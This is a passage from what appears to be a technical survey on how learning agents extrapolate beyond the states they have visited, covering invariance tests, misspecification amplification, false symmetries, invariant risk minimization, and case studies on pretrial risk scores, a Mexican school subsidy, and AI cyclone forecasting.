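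Detecting subtle asymmetries is also computationally intractable, as Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025) show in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, but a randomized method can estimate, to within a constant factor, how far a distribution is from symmetric. They also bound the probability of missing a violation, which they believe no earlier test for general groups did with finite data. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* develops this approach for compact groups, which include rotations but not shifts along an infinite line.

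### Testing invariance across past policies

Peters and colleagues test invariance by comparing regressions across environments. An agent that knows a mechanism's inputs can also check whether its predictions improve when it knows which policy or setting was in force. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, do this by training one model to predict an outcome from the inputs alone and another that also receives a label for the setting. Their opening example is diagnosing disease from scans made by different brands of machine. If knowing the brand improves the predictions, the relation between scan and disease differs between brands.

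A model class that is too simple can produce a false violation of invariance. Müller and colleagues warn that this can happen when linear models are fitted to a nonlinear relation. For example, suppose f(x) = x² under every policy, but one policy visits states from 0 to 1 and another visits states from 1 to 2. The best-fitting lines have slopes of 1 and 3, so an agent that fits lines will conclude that the mechanism changed. An agent with too little data or too weak a model can also miss a real violation, because a label that does matter may not improve its predictions.

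The two policies should also have visited some of the same inputs. If they overlap only at x = 1, the agent can attribute any difference between the data to the shape of f instead of a change in the mechanism. When they do overlap, comparing them can reveal unrecorded causes. Suppose a hard push moves a box 1 metre on a wet floor and 0.5 metres on a dry one, half of all days are wet, and a human operator pushes hard only on wet days. In the operator's records, hard pushes always move the box 1 metre, so the agent has no sign from these records alone that a variable is missing. A robot that pushes hard every day will average 0.75 metres, and the difference shows that the recorded variables leave something out.

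Passing such a test supports the assumption only for the kinds of change that past policies made. In the earlier heater and thermometer example, a model that used both readings passed because nobody had yet tampered with the thermometer. An agent that compares its own successive policies must also allow for environmental changes over time, such as wear. Alternating between the policies helps, because slow changes then affect both about equally.

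### Holding out part of the visited region

An agent can practice extrapolating by fitting a model to part of its visited region and predicting the rest. A random split would not test this, because training points would surround each test point. In Pitis and colleagues' navigation task, the model without factored structure looked better on the recorded data, but holding out whole combinations might have exposed its weakness. For a low-rank table, the agent can hold out a block, and for a symmetry it can hold out all the data from one orientation.

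An agent with data on [0, 1] could rehearse a prediction at x = 2 by fitting a line on [0, 0.5] and predicting f(1), since each prediction reaches beyond its interval by the interval's own width. If f(x) = x + 0.08x², the rehearsal is off by 0.0425, while the real prediction is off by 0.17. The rehearsal reveals the curvature but understates the error by a factor of four, because a quadratic term grows fourfold when distances double. For a cubic term, the factor would be eight. An agent with a narrower visited region has to rehearse over shorter distances and scale up the result more.

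The method assumes that the unvisited region relates to the visited region as the held-out part relates to the rest of the visited data. If f is linear up to x = 1 and bends there, a linear fit predicts every held-out part of [0, 1] perfectly but is wrong beyond x = 1. Reusing the held-out data also weakens the method. If an engineer tries 50 structures and keeps the one that best predicts the held-out part, its success there is no longer an independent check, because it was chosen for that success.

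### Whether a survived test counts as evidence

Nobody in this debate thinks that on-policy tests can prove a structure, but defenders of a structure argue that the tests can still provide good evidence for it. Hühnerbein and colleagues trace the idea of invalidation to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation. Popper also thought that it counts in a theory's favor to survive severe tests, meaning tests it would probably have failed if it were false. The line in the running example could have failed at any point on [0, 1].

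Suppose an agent considers three hypotheses. The test passes 95% of the time under the line or the late bend, and 5% of the time under the curve.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the test | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Straight everywhere | 40% | 64% |
| Curved everywhere | 40% | 3% |
| Straight to x = 1, then bent | 20% | 32% |

The pass raises the line's probability from 40% to 64%, so the defenders are right that it is evidence for the line. But it raises the probability of a late bend by the same proportion, so the line is still only twice as likely as the bend. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would drop the curve from its uncertainty set but keep the bend. If the bend makes x = 2 look bad enough, the agent will stay where it is.

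The argument then depends on how likely a late bend was beforehand. Defenders can reply that x = 1 is only where the agent happened to stop, so a change exactly there would be a coincidence. Suppose f has one bend, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the agent has seen no bend up to x = 1, the chance that it comes before x = 1.05 is about 0.6%, and the chance that it comes before x = 2 is about 11%. The reply is therefore reasonable for small steps past x = 1, but it weakens with distance.

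The coincidence argument fails if the agent stopped at x = 1 for a reason connected with f. Engineers limit a machine to the range where it behaves well, and cautious agents avoid places that look dangerous, so the edge of the visited region may be where the behaviour changes. Using the argument therefore requires finding out why the data end where they do.

An agent can also test linearity at the edge of the visited states by deviating slightly from its policy. If the slope of f changes by 1 at x = 1, then f(1.05) differs from the line's prediction by 0.05. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, averaging 16 measurements there gives a standard error of 0.025, which is small enough to detect the change. Detecting a slope change of 0.1 equally well takes 1,600 measurements. Measurements at x = 1.05 cannot reveal a bend at x = 1.5, however many the agent takes.

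The agent can repeat the test as it moves outward. Smith and Doyle similarly suggest using model invalidation to detect faults while a machine is running. Gradual wear may show up as a slow rise in the perturbation or noise needed to explain the data, and a sudden failure as a jump. An agent that leaves its visited region can watch for the same signs and turn back, if it detects the change before taking a step it can't undo.

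## What errors follow when the assumed structure is false

A pessimistic agent takes its worst case only over models that satisfy its structural assumption. If the assumption is false, the agent's uncertainty set may exclude the true environment, and more data can make the agent certain of a wrong answer. Some assumptions give nearly correct predictions when they are nearly true, while others fail completely.

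### Intervals that close on a wrong answer

Suppose an agent in the running example assumes a line and measures f 50 times at x = 0 and 50 times at x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Its 95% interval for f(2) runs from about 1.94 to 2.06. With 10,000 measurements, it runs from 1.994 to 2.006. If the mirror assumption is the true one, f(2) is 0, and the extra data have made the agent more confident in an estimate that is off by 2.

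If the agent moves to x = 2, it at least discovers its mistake. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives an example in which the agent never does. An action's true reward is 0.5 times its first feature minus 0.5 times its second, plus or minus an error of at most 0.1. At first the agent sees only actions with features (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Without the errors, their rewards would be 0.05 and −0.05, but the errors change them to −0.05 and 0.05. The agent therefore learns weights of −0.5 and 0.5, both with the wrong sign.

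The agent then repeatedly chooses between an action with features (2, 1), whose true value is 0.5, and one with features (0, 0), whose true value is 0. It estimates the first action's value as −0.5, and with enough data the interval around that estimate excludes 0. (The paper gives the limit as −1, but its formulas give −0.5.) The agent therefore always picks the second action and never sees the reward that would correct its estimate.

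Lattimore and colleagues' agent is optimistic, meaning it picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end. Optimism normally makes an agent explore, but it can't once the interval has shrunk to a single value.

### How a misfit grows in a linear class

Let e be the largest gap between the true function and the nearest linear one over all states, visited or not. If the agent has data on [0, 1], the error at x = 2 can reach 4e. The true function can be e below the nearest line at x = 0 and e above it at x = 1. The line that the agent fits to its data is then 3e above the nearest line at x = 2, where the true function can be e below it.

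The mirror reaches this limit. The nearest line to it on [0, 2] is the constant 0.5, so e is 0.5 and the agent's error is 2, or 4e. If the agent had data only on [0.9, 1], the limit would be 22e. These factors differ from the Chebyshev multipliers because e also limits the misfit in the unvisited region, which the agent can't measure.

For an agent with d features, the misfit contributes an error of at most

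e · √(n · φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where n is the number of visits and φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ is the quantity that determined the width of a linear agent's interval. The width shrinks as n grows because noise averages out. This error doesn't shrink, because each further visit to a state repeats the same misfit, and the factor n cancels the growth of Λ.

Lattimore and colleagues show that an agent free to choose its test actions can keep the square root below √(2d) for every action by testing at most about 4d · log log d + 16 of them. The action it then picks is within about 2e(1 + √(2d)) of the best. With 100 features, the agent needs at most about 627 tests and loses at most about 30e, even if there are billions of actions.

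Achieving a smaller loss can take an extremely large number of trials. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. With enough dimensions, every action can have a feature vector of length 1 that is nearly at right angles to all the others. A linear function that uses the good action's vector as its weights then equals 1 for that action and almost 0 for the rest, so the rewards are close to linear. But trying a bad action rules out only that action. With a million actions and a misfit of 0.25, about 1,770 features are enough, and the agent needs about 500,000 trials on average to find the good action.

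The idea comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), who applied it to sequences of actions in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They assume that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that linear functions approximate the values of every policy with an error of order √(H/d), where H is the number of steps and d is the number of features. With 10 steps and 100,000 features, that error is about 0.01, ignoring constants. The number of trials needed to find a near-optimal policy can still grow exponentially with H, even if the agent knows where every action leads. If the error is exactly zero and the agent can start from any state it chooses, the number is only polynomial.

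Removing the error doesn't help an agent that can reach states only by taking actions. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, assume that the optimal policy's values are exactly linear and that the best action is clearly better than the second best. In their environment, nearly every move has at least a 50% chance of ending the useful part of the episode. The agent can learn which action is best only by choosing it by chance or by surviving to the last step, and both are exponentially unlikely.

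If an agent only has to predict well on its own data, its error is not multiplied by √d. Lattimore and colleagues note that its average squared error on that data approaches the order of e² as data accumulate.

Some classes of functions amplify errors less. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), Maran and Szepesvári showed in 2025 that the exact amplification factor for least squares is the *Lebesgue constant*, which measures how much the fitting procedure can magnify an error. In the running example, this is the factor of 3 between the misfit at the visited points and the error of the fitted line at x = 2. For some kernels, the 2026 paper uses a different method to replace the square-root growth with logarithmic or slightly faster growth.

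### When a new policy concentrates on rare states

A learner can make large errors even in states that appear in its data, if those states are rare in the data and common under the new policy. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this *misspecification amplification*. They assume that some function in the class is within e of the truth everywhere, and that no state is more than C times as common under the new policy as in the data.

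Suppose e = 0.05, C = 100, and the agent chooses between two functions by least squares. One function is off by 0.05 everywhere. The other is right on 99% of the data and off by 0.499 on the remaining 1%. The second has a slightly lower average squared error, so with enough data the agent chooses it. If the new policy spends all its time in that 1%, the second function's squared error is about 0.25, or 100 times the first's. In general, least squares can multiply the squared error by C, even with unlimited data.

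Amortila and colleagues propose *disagreement-based regression*, which compares two functions only where their predictions differ by at least some threshold, such as 3e. In the example, the threshold is 0.15. The two functions differ by only 0.05 in 99% of the data, so those states are left out of the comparison. In the remaining 1% they differ by more than 0.4, and the first function is clearly better. With many candidates, the method compares each function with every other and picks the one whose worst result is best. Its squared error under the new policy is at most 17e² plus a term that shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

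Because of the constant of 17, the guarantee is useful mainly when C is large. The vanishing term is proportional to C, so the agent still needs some data from every state the new policy visits. Amortila and colleagues acknowledge that the method as stated does not appear computationally practical.

The result matters for linear agents because their main advantage was needing data from every feature direction rather than every state. With data from every state, disagreement-based regression gives a loss of order e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the data cover only the feature directions, earlier lower bounds imply that an efficient learner can't avoid a loss that grows with e times the square root of the coverage number. In the earlier example where one direction made up 1% of the data, the coverage number was about 101, so the misfit could grow about tenfold.

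A shift in the states the agent visits does much less harm when the model class is correct. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) found this in experiments with polynomial regression, where the size of the shift hardly affected the error of a correctly specified model. The agent can also collect data in the states its new policy reaches. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that imitation learners can reduce error amplification by querying the expert interactively. An agent with a fixed dataset can't do this, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a loss bound for such agents in which the misspecification term remains however much data they have.

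### False symmetries

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) distinguishes three ways in which an assumed symmetry can relate to the truth. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, apply the distinction to individual states. For a visited state and its transformed copy, the symmetry is:

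- *correct* if the copy is also in the visited region and behaves as the symmetry predicts
- *incorrect* if the copy is in the visited region and behaves differently
- *extrinsic* if the copy is outside the visited region

Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove lower limits on the error caused by assuming an incorrect symmetry. A model that must give the same answer throughout an orbit does best by predicting the orbit's average, so its mean squared error is at least the variance of the true values within the orbits. If the model predicts labels instead, it does best by choosing the most common label in each orbit.

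Suppose f(x) = x, but an agent wrongly assumes that f is symmetric about x = 0.5, so it must predict the same value at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. If it visits both points equally often, it predicts 0.5 at each, with a mean squared error of 0.09 over its visits. If it visits x = 0.2 nine times as often as x = 0.8, it predicts 0.26, and the mean squared error falls to about 0.03, but the error at x = 0.8 rises from 0.3 to 0.54. If it visits only x = 0.2, it observes no error, but its prediction at x = 0.8 is off by 0.6. The assumed symmetry is then extrinsic, meaning that it maps visited states to unvisited ones, so the agent's data can't show that it is false.

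Experiments matched the theory closely. In one, a network had to recognise printed digits while treating 90° rotations and reflections as irrelevant, which makes a 6 and a 9 the same. In theory, its accuracy could be at most 90%, or slightly more in fonts where a rotated 9 differs from a 6. The network scored 92.5%, against 96.6% for an ordinary network. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from 6s and 9s, which it recognised 63% and 76% of the time.

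In a second experiment, a robot either stacked two objects, a task where left and right don't matter, or sorted them by pushing one left and the other right. A policy network with mirror symmetry can only guess in the sorting task, so if a fraction c of the tasks are stacking, its success rate is at most 0.5 + 0.5c. Its measured performance stayed close to that limit.

These limits apply to states that occur in the data. The 2022 paper suggested that extrinsic symmetry may help a network learn about those states, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that it can also do harm. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so the mirrored scenes never occurred in the data. The symmetric network succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one, because it had to learn the shades to tell left from right. Neither result limits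 the error in the unvisited copies, which an agent relies on when it uses symmetry to predict unvisited states.

When an agent plans over many steps, a symmetry that fails in one place can cause errors elsewhere. Suppose two rooms look like mirror images, but an obstacle in the left one lowers that room's value from 10 to 5. An agent that assumes symmetry and has learned from the right-hand room overestimates the left-hand one by 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it also overestimates the state one step before that room by up to 4.5 and the state before that by up to 4.05. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) addresses this by reducing local symmetry errors during each value update, before they spread.

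### Failures of learned invariance

Peters and colleagues look for invariant relations among recorded variables, but for a camera image, no single pixel is likely to be a cause. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which trains a network to turn the input into features such that one predictor built on them is best in every training environment. That condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version, IRMv1, checks only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would reduce the loss. It minimizes

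Σ [Rₑ(φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

where the sum runs over environments, Rₑ is the loss in environment e, φ is the network's prediction, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) test this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* on a problem with two bits. The outcome Y is −1 or 1, and each bit equals Y except for some errors. Suppose the first bit is wrong 25% of the time in every environment, while the second is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Ordinary training relies on the second bit, and its loss rises to 0.985 in a new environment where that bit is wrong 90% of the time. IRM uses only the first bit and has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. A solution that exactly satisfies the weaker condition does equally well here.

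The weaker condition fails when the first bit is wrong 10% of the time and the second 20% or 25% of the time:

| Method | Loss, second bit wrong 20% | Wrong 25% | Wrong 90% (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the weaker condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method was meant to ignore the second bit, but it relies on that bit more than ordinary training does. When the first bit is 1, it predicts 0.96 if the second bit agrees and 0.29 if it disagrees. These predictions pass the check because rescaling them wouldn't reduce the loss in either training environment. Kamath and colleagues prove that adding more training environments, even infinitely many, does not always fix this. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) similarly concludes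 that a small penalty is not enough to exclude features whose relation to the outcome varies.

The full definition also fails if the agent has seen too few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) consider linear problems with some invariant features and k others whose relation to the label changes between environments. They prove that IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than k environments, apart from degenerate cases. With k or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss uses changing features.

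Suppose two changing features have equal noise. Their averages for positive cases are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative cases. The sum of the two features averages 4 for positive cases in both environments, so it looks invariant. In a third environment, where the averages are −1 and −3, the sum averages −4, and a predictor that relies on it gets the direction wrong. An agent with a hundred such features would need data from at least 101 environments.

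For nonlinear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. Like the straight line that bends at x = 1, it changes its behavior away from the training data. With 1,000 changing features and a suitable choice of what counts as near, it differs from the correct predictor on less than one in a trillion training cases. In a distant environment where the changing features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough, it gets almost every case wrong. Only training environments that roughly cover the range of possible environments would rule out this predictor, and they point out that ordinary training might then do just as well.

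Other methods look for a predictor whose loss is the same in every environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that this can select an effect instead of a cause. In the heater and thermometer example, suppose the other influences on the room's temperature have a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in another, while the thermometer's error always has a variance of 0.5. Predicting the temperature from the heater has a mean squared error of 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. Reading it off the thermometer has a mean squared error of 0.5 in both, so the method selects the thermometer. The prediction fails when a policy tampers with the thermometer. A method that required only the average outcome for each input to stay the same would have kept the heater.

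*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the underlying principle, arguing that a relation that holds across environments reveals how the outcome arises. The two-bit example doesn't refute this, since IRM as defined had a loss of 0.18 in the new environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results are a more serious problem for an agent with few past policies, because many relations that hold under all of those policies may fail under the next one.

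### Gradual and abrupt failures

Whether an assumption fails gradually depends partly on how the environment violates it:

| Assumption | Violation with a limited effect | Violation with an abrupt effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at most L | The true limit is slightly above L | f has a jump |
| Linearity | f stays within e of one line everywhere | f bends just beyond the data |
| Low rank | Entries are slightly off and the pivot is large | An extra factor affects only untried actions |
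| Symmetry | Copies differ by at most e | An obstacle exists on only one side |
| Causal invariance | A known mechanism drifts slightly | The agent mistakes an effect for a cause |

If the agent assumes L = 2 but f has slope −3 beyond x = 1, then f(2) is −2, which is 1 below the agent's interval. In the table with known entries 2, 4 and 3, if every entry is only within 0.1 of a rank-one table, the missing entry lies between about 5.3 and 6.8 instead of being exactly 6.

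Treating an approximate invariance as exact is unusually safe, because an error of e doesn't grow with the distance between a state and its copy. But the error does grow with the number of transformations the agent combines. For example, if f is symmetric about x = 0 and x = 1 only to within e, predicting f(101) from f(1) takes 100 reflections, and the error can reach 100e.

### Widening the set by an allowance

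An agent that expects a gradual failure can add every function within e of its class to the consistent set. In the running example, this widens the linear agent's interval for f(2) from exactly 2 to 2 ± 4e:

| Allowance e | Interval for f(2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 4 |

The interval first includes the mirror's value of 0 at e = 0.5. From e = 3 on, it covers the whole known range from −10 to 10, so the linear assumption no longer narrows the prediction.

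Lattimore and colleagues repair their example in which both weights had the wrong sign by adding an allowance of 3 to each side of the interval for the action with features (2, 1). The interval then runs from about −3.5 to 2.5, so the optimistic agent tries the action and discovers that its reward is 0.5. A pessimistic agent would also have a valid interval, but it would still choose the action with a reward of 0.

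Someone has to supply e, the size of the misfit, because the misfit may be zero in visited states and large elsewhere. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) widens its confidence radius by e · √d if e is known. It also proves that above some finite value of e, the linear structure no longer reduces the minimum number of measurements, so knowing that the model is wrong, with no limit on how wrong, is equivalent to having no structure.

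A limit on model error that varies between actions may be easier to justify. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows more error for actions that fall further short of the best one. The model must therefore be accurate for actions nearly as good as the best, but can be poor for the rest.

### Keeping rival assumptions

For abrupt failures, the agent can keep several assumptions and take the union of their consistent sets. The line and the mirror together put f(2) at either 2 or 0. The union contains the true value if at least one assumption is true, whereas intersecting the intervals, as in the example of the three clinicians, requires all of them to be true. If each assumption comes with a 95% interval and at least one assumption is true, the union contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

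The drawback of pessimism is that the most unfavourable assumption in the set determines the agent's decision. If the set includes the mirror, the agent stays at x = 1 even if it assigns the line a much higher probability. Adding another rival assumption can lower the worst case but never raise it.

A union is most useful when its models predict different values but lead to the same decision. In the table with entries 2, 4 and 3, for example, the agent can try action 2 in state 2 without deciding between the additive and rank-one models, because it is the better choice under both.

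### Soft constraints

Instead of requiring a structure exactly, an agent can penalise departures from it. Suppose it has one measurement each at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8, with values 0.2 and 0.8, and applies a false mirror at x = 0.5 by minimizing

(a − 0.2)² + (b − 0.8)² + (a − b)²

where a and b are its predictions at the two points. The result is a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. With 100 measurements at each point and the same penalty, the predictions are about 0.21 and 0.79, so the data have almost overruled the assumption.

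At an unvisited point, there are no data to override a soft constraint. An agent that softly applies the mirror at x = 1 still predicts f(2) = f(0) = 0, because that value makes the penalty zero and fits the data as well as any other would. Softening a constraint therefore lets data correct errors from incorrect symmetries, but not from extrinsic ones. A curvature penalty has the same limitation, since a straight continuation always has the lowest penalty.

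### Reporting the smallest violation that changes the decision

If nobody can defend a particular value for the allowance e, the agent can report how large a violation would change its choice. In the running example, the linear agent's worst case at x = 2 is 2 − 4e, and it gets 1 by staying at x = 1, so it should move if e is below 0.25. The engineer can ask whether f could depart from a line by 0.25 anywhere between 0 and 2. Anyone who thinks the mirror is possible has to answer yes, because the mirror departs by 0.5.

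A limit on e has to be judged together with the range over which it applies. For a move to x = 10, the same calculation gives a worst case of 10 − 20e, which exceeds 1 as long as e is below 0.45. The longer move tolerates a larger e than the shorter one, but it requires f to stay within 0.45 of a single line all the way from 0 to 10. An engineer may find that much harder to believe than a limit of 0.25 from 0 to 2.

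## What happened when the assumptions were tried on real data

An agent cannot use data from the states it has visited to measure how badly an assumption fails in unvisited ones, but researchers can sometimes check afterwards. Some compare their prediction of a programme's effect with the effect measured in an experiment, or hide part of their data and check their predictions against it. Others keep the data fixed, change the assumption, and see how much the recommended action changes.

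### A risk score that never varied

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial may receive a sheet of risk scores called the Public Safety Assessment, which includes a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. An arrestee gets 0 to 6 points for factors such as a current violent offence and is flagged at 4 or more. The unvisited region consists of the cases this fixed rule never produces, such as an unflagged arrestee with 5 points or a flagged one with 3.

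Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, asked whether the county could safely change the rule anyway. They had data on 1,891 first arrests from an experiment in which one judge saw the sheet in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The experiment didn't vary the flag, but it let them estimate how much showing the judge the sheet changed the rate of violent crime at each number of points. They made their structural assumption about this effect rather than the crime rate. Someone with 6 points may be much more likely to commit a violent crime than someone with none, yet showing the sheet could have a similar effect in both cases.

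The method is pessimistic. It takes the consistent set of effect functions, widened by a confidence band to allow for noise, and picks the rule with the best worst-case improvement over the existing one. The existing rule is also a candidate, with an improvement of exactly zero, so if the assumption is true, the chosen rule is unlikely to be worse, apart from sampling error.

Unlike the pessimistic agent that stays at x = 1, this method can recommend a change, because part of the benefit is certain. Ben-Michael and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to each flag, since flags can lead to detention, and a loss of u to each violent crime. If u is 7, removing a flag is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of a violent crime by less than one in seven, so the assumption only has to keep the largest possible increase below that limit.

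They first considered moving the threshold, and assumed that the effect changes by at most a fixed amount per point. They set that amount by multiplying the largest jump between neighbouring estimates by a factor C between 1 and 10. The largest jump was 0.016 for unflagged arrestees and 0.433 for flagged ones. With C = 3, the effect of an unflagged sheet can change by only about 0.05 per point, which tightly constrains predictions about leaving the flag off at 4 or 5 points. The effect of a flagged sheet can change by 1.3 per point, which barely constrains predictions about flagging people with fewer than 4. The data could therefore support a more lenient threshold but not a stricter one.

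For u up to 7, the method raised the threshold to at least 6, even with C = 10. A threshold of 6 would remove 95% of the flags. With C = 3, the method returned to the existing threshold once u reached 13.

The constant of 0.016 is the weak point because it comes from arrestees with 0 to 3 points. The sheet had little effect on the judge's bail decisions in those cases, so it is not surprising that its effect on crime hardly varied. Above 4 points, showing the sheet raised the share of cash bail decisions by more than 30 percentage points. An unflagged sheet might also affect decisions about these people more than decisions about those with 0 to 3 points. Even ten times 0.016 is less than half the jump between 5 and 6 points in the flagged cases.

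Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried changing how much each risk factor counts. This required a different assumption, about how the factors combine. The table shows what the method recommended at a confidence level of 80%.

| Part of the assessment | Assumption about the effect | Safe change |
|---|---|---|
| Violence flag, threshold | Limited change per point | Raise it from 4 to 6, unless u is high |
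| Violence flag, weights | Factors add up | Count violent offences and convictions less, if u is below 14 |
| Violence flag, weights | Pairs of factors can interact | None |
| Scores for missing court and for any new crime | Either of the last two | None |

Under the additive assumption, the data can determine each factor's contribution because every factor occurs in both flagged and unflagged cases. If pairs of factors can interact, the data can't determine every pair's contribution, because some pairs always trigger the flag, such as a current violent offence with three or more earlier violent convictions. The other two scores have six levels each, so even an additive model would need data on every value of a factor at all six levels. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a form of width to measure how much the data leave undetermined, and for these scores it was at or near its maximum.

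The new weights are therefore safe only if the factors don't interact, and the researchers found some evidence of interaction in their own tests. They warn against reading too much into the result. Choosing u also requires a judgement about values, which they leave to policymakers and the communities affected. They cite a survey in which half of the respondents rated being assaulted as equivalent to between five days and six months in detention. By those ratings, an assault is between one sixth and six times as bad as a month in detention. A flag is usually less serious than a month in detention, so the right u may be higher.

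### Predicting a subsidy from families who did not get one

Nobody has reported how the new Dane County rules would perform, but economists could check a similar prediction against experimental results in Mexico. The PROGRESA programme paid families whose children attended school, and an experiment compared villages with and without the programme. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, estimated a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They used no data from after the programme began, so every subsidized choice was in the unvisited region.

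A simplified version with a single decision shows how untreated families can be informative. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000, its child could earn 300 by working, and the subsidy for attending school is 100. The family will have 1,100 if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidized family with an income of 1,100 and a child who could earn 200 faces the same two totals. Since wages differ between communities, the data can contain such families.

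The assumption matches an unvisited situation to a visited one, much as a symmetry does. It requires that parents care only about how much money they would have, not where it comes from. If some parents took the subsidy as a sign that officials consider school important, they might respond more strongly than predicted from the wage data. The two families must also be alike in other respects that affect the choice.

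The model's predictions tracked the results of the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to find a different payment schedule that should increase average schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment supports this prediction only indirectly, because parents' responses to the original payments could match the model even if their responses to a very different schedule would not.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

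Todd and Wolpin wrote down the mechanism they expected to stay the same. Most AI weather models have to learn such regularities from past weather. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one model could learn regularities that hold for storms stronger than any in its training data. The model was FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015.

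Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 or above, and a quarter of the data. They made three other reduced datasets and trained five networks on each version, starting from different random weights. They then tested the networks on forecasting 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

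| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Far too weak, with pressures barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Much better than with none anywhere |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Much better than with none anywhere |

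The second row shows that the smaller amount of data does not explain the result in the third. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) with each version. With the full data, nearly all the forecasts reached Category 5 strength. With strong cyclones removed from the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first, and none fell below 980 hPa within five days. When forecasts started from storms that were already strong, the networks predicted that the storms would weaken towards the pressures in the training data.

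The networks forecast global weather, weaker cyclones, and the paths of the strongest cyclones as well as the others did, so a user would have seen no warning in their performance on familiar weather.

Checking whether low pressure occurred in the training data would not have helped either, because it did. Sun and colleagues left in storms outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that condensing water releases, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Even if an agent has encountered a value before, it may not have encountered it in the same combination with other values.

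The last two rows are more encouraging. Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean forecast that every tested storm there would intensify, and they predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The networks evidently learned something that applied across oceans, although Sun and colleagues had not built in an assumption that cyclones work the same way in every ocean. The input implicitly contains information about location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

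These networks were still trained on many strong cyclones. About half of the cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed in the worldwide test were in the Western Pacific, and about 9% were in the North Atlantic. The forecasts may have been worse than with the full data because there were fewer examples to train on.

They also tested the networks against a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a cyclone should approximately balance the pressure differences. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, both the networks trained on all storms and those trained without strong ones violated this balance. The violation therefore doesn't explain why only the networks trained without strong storms failed, and enforcing the balance might not fix the problem.

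Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, partly because training it took little compute, and expected similar networks to have the same limitation. Newer models have since done very well at predicting the location of cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using 178 cyclones in all. FGN, the best of the three, predicted location better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. The two models they tested on 2025 storms still underestimated peak winds.

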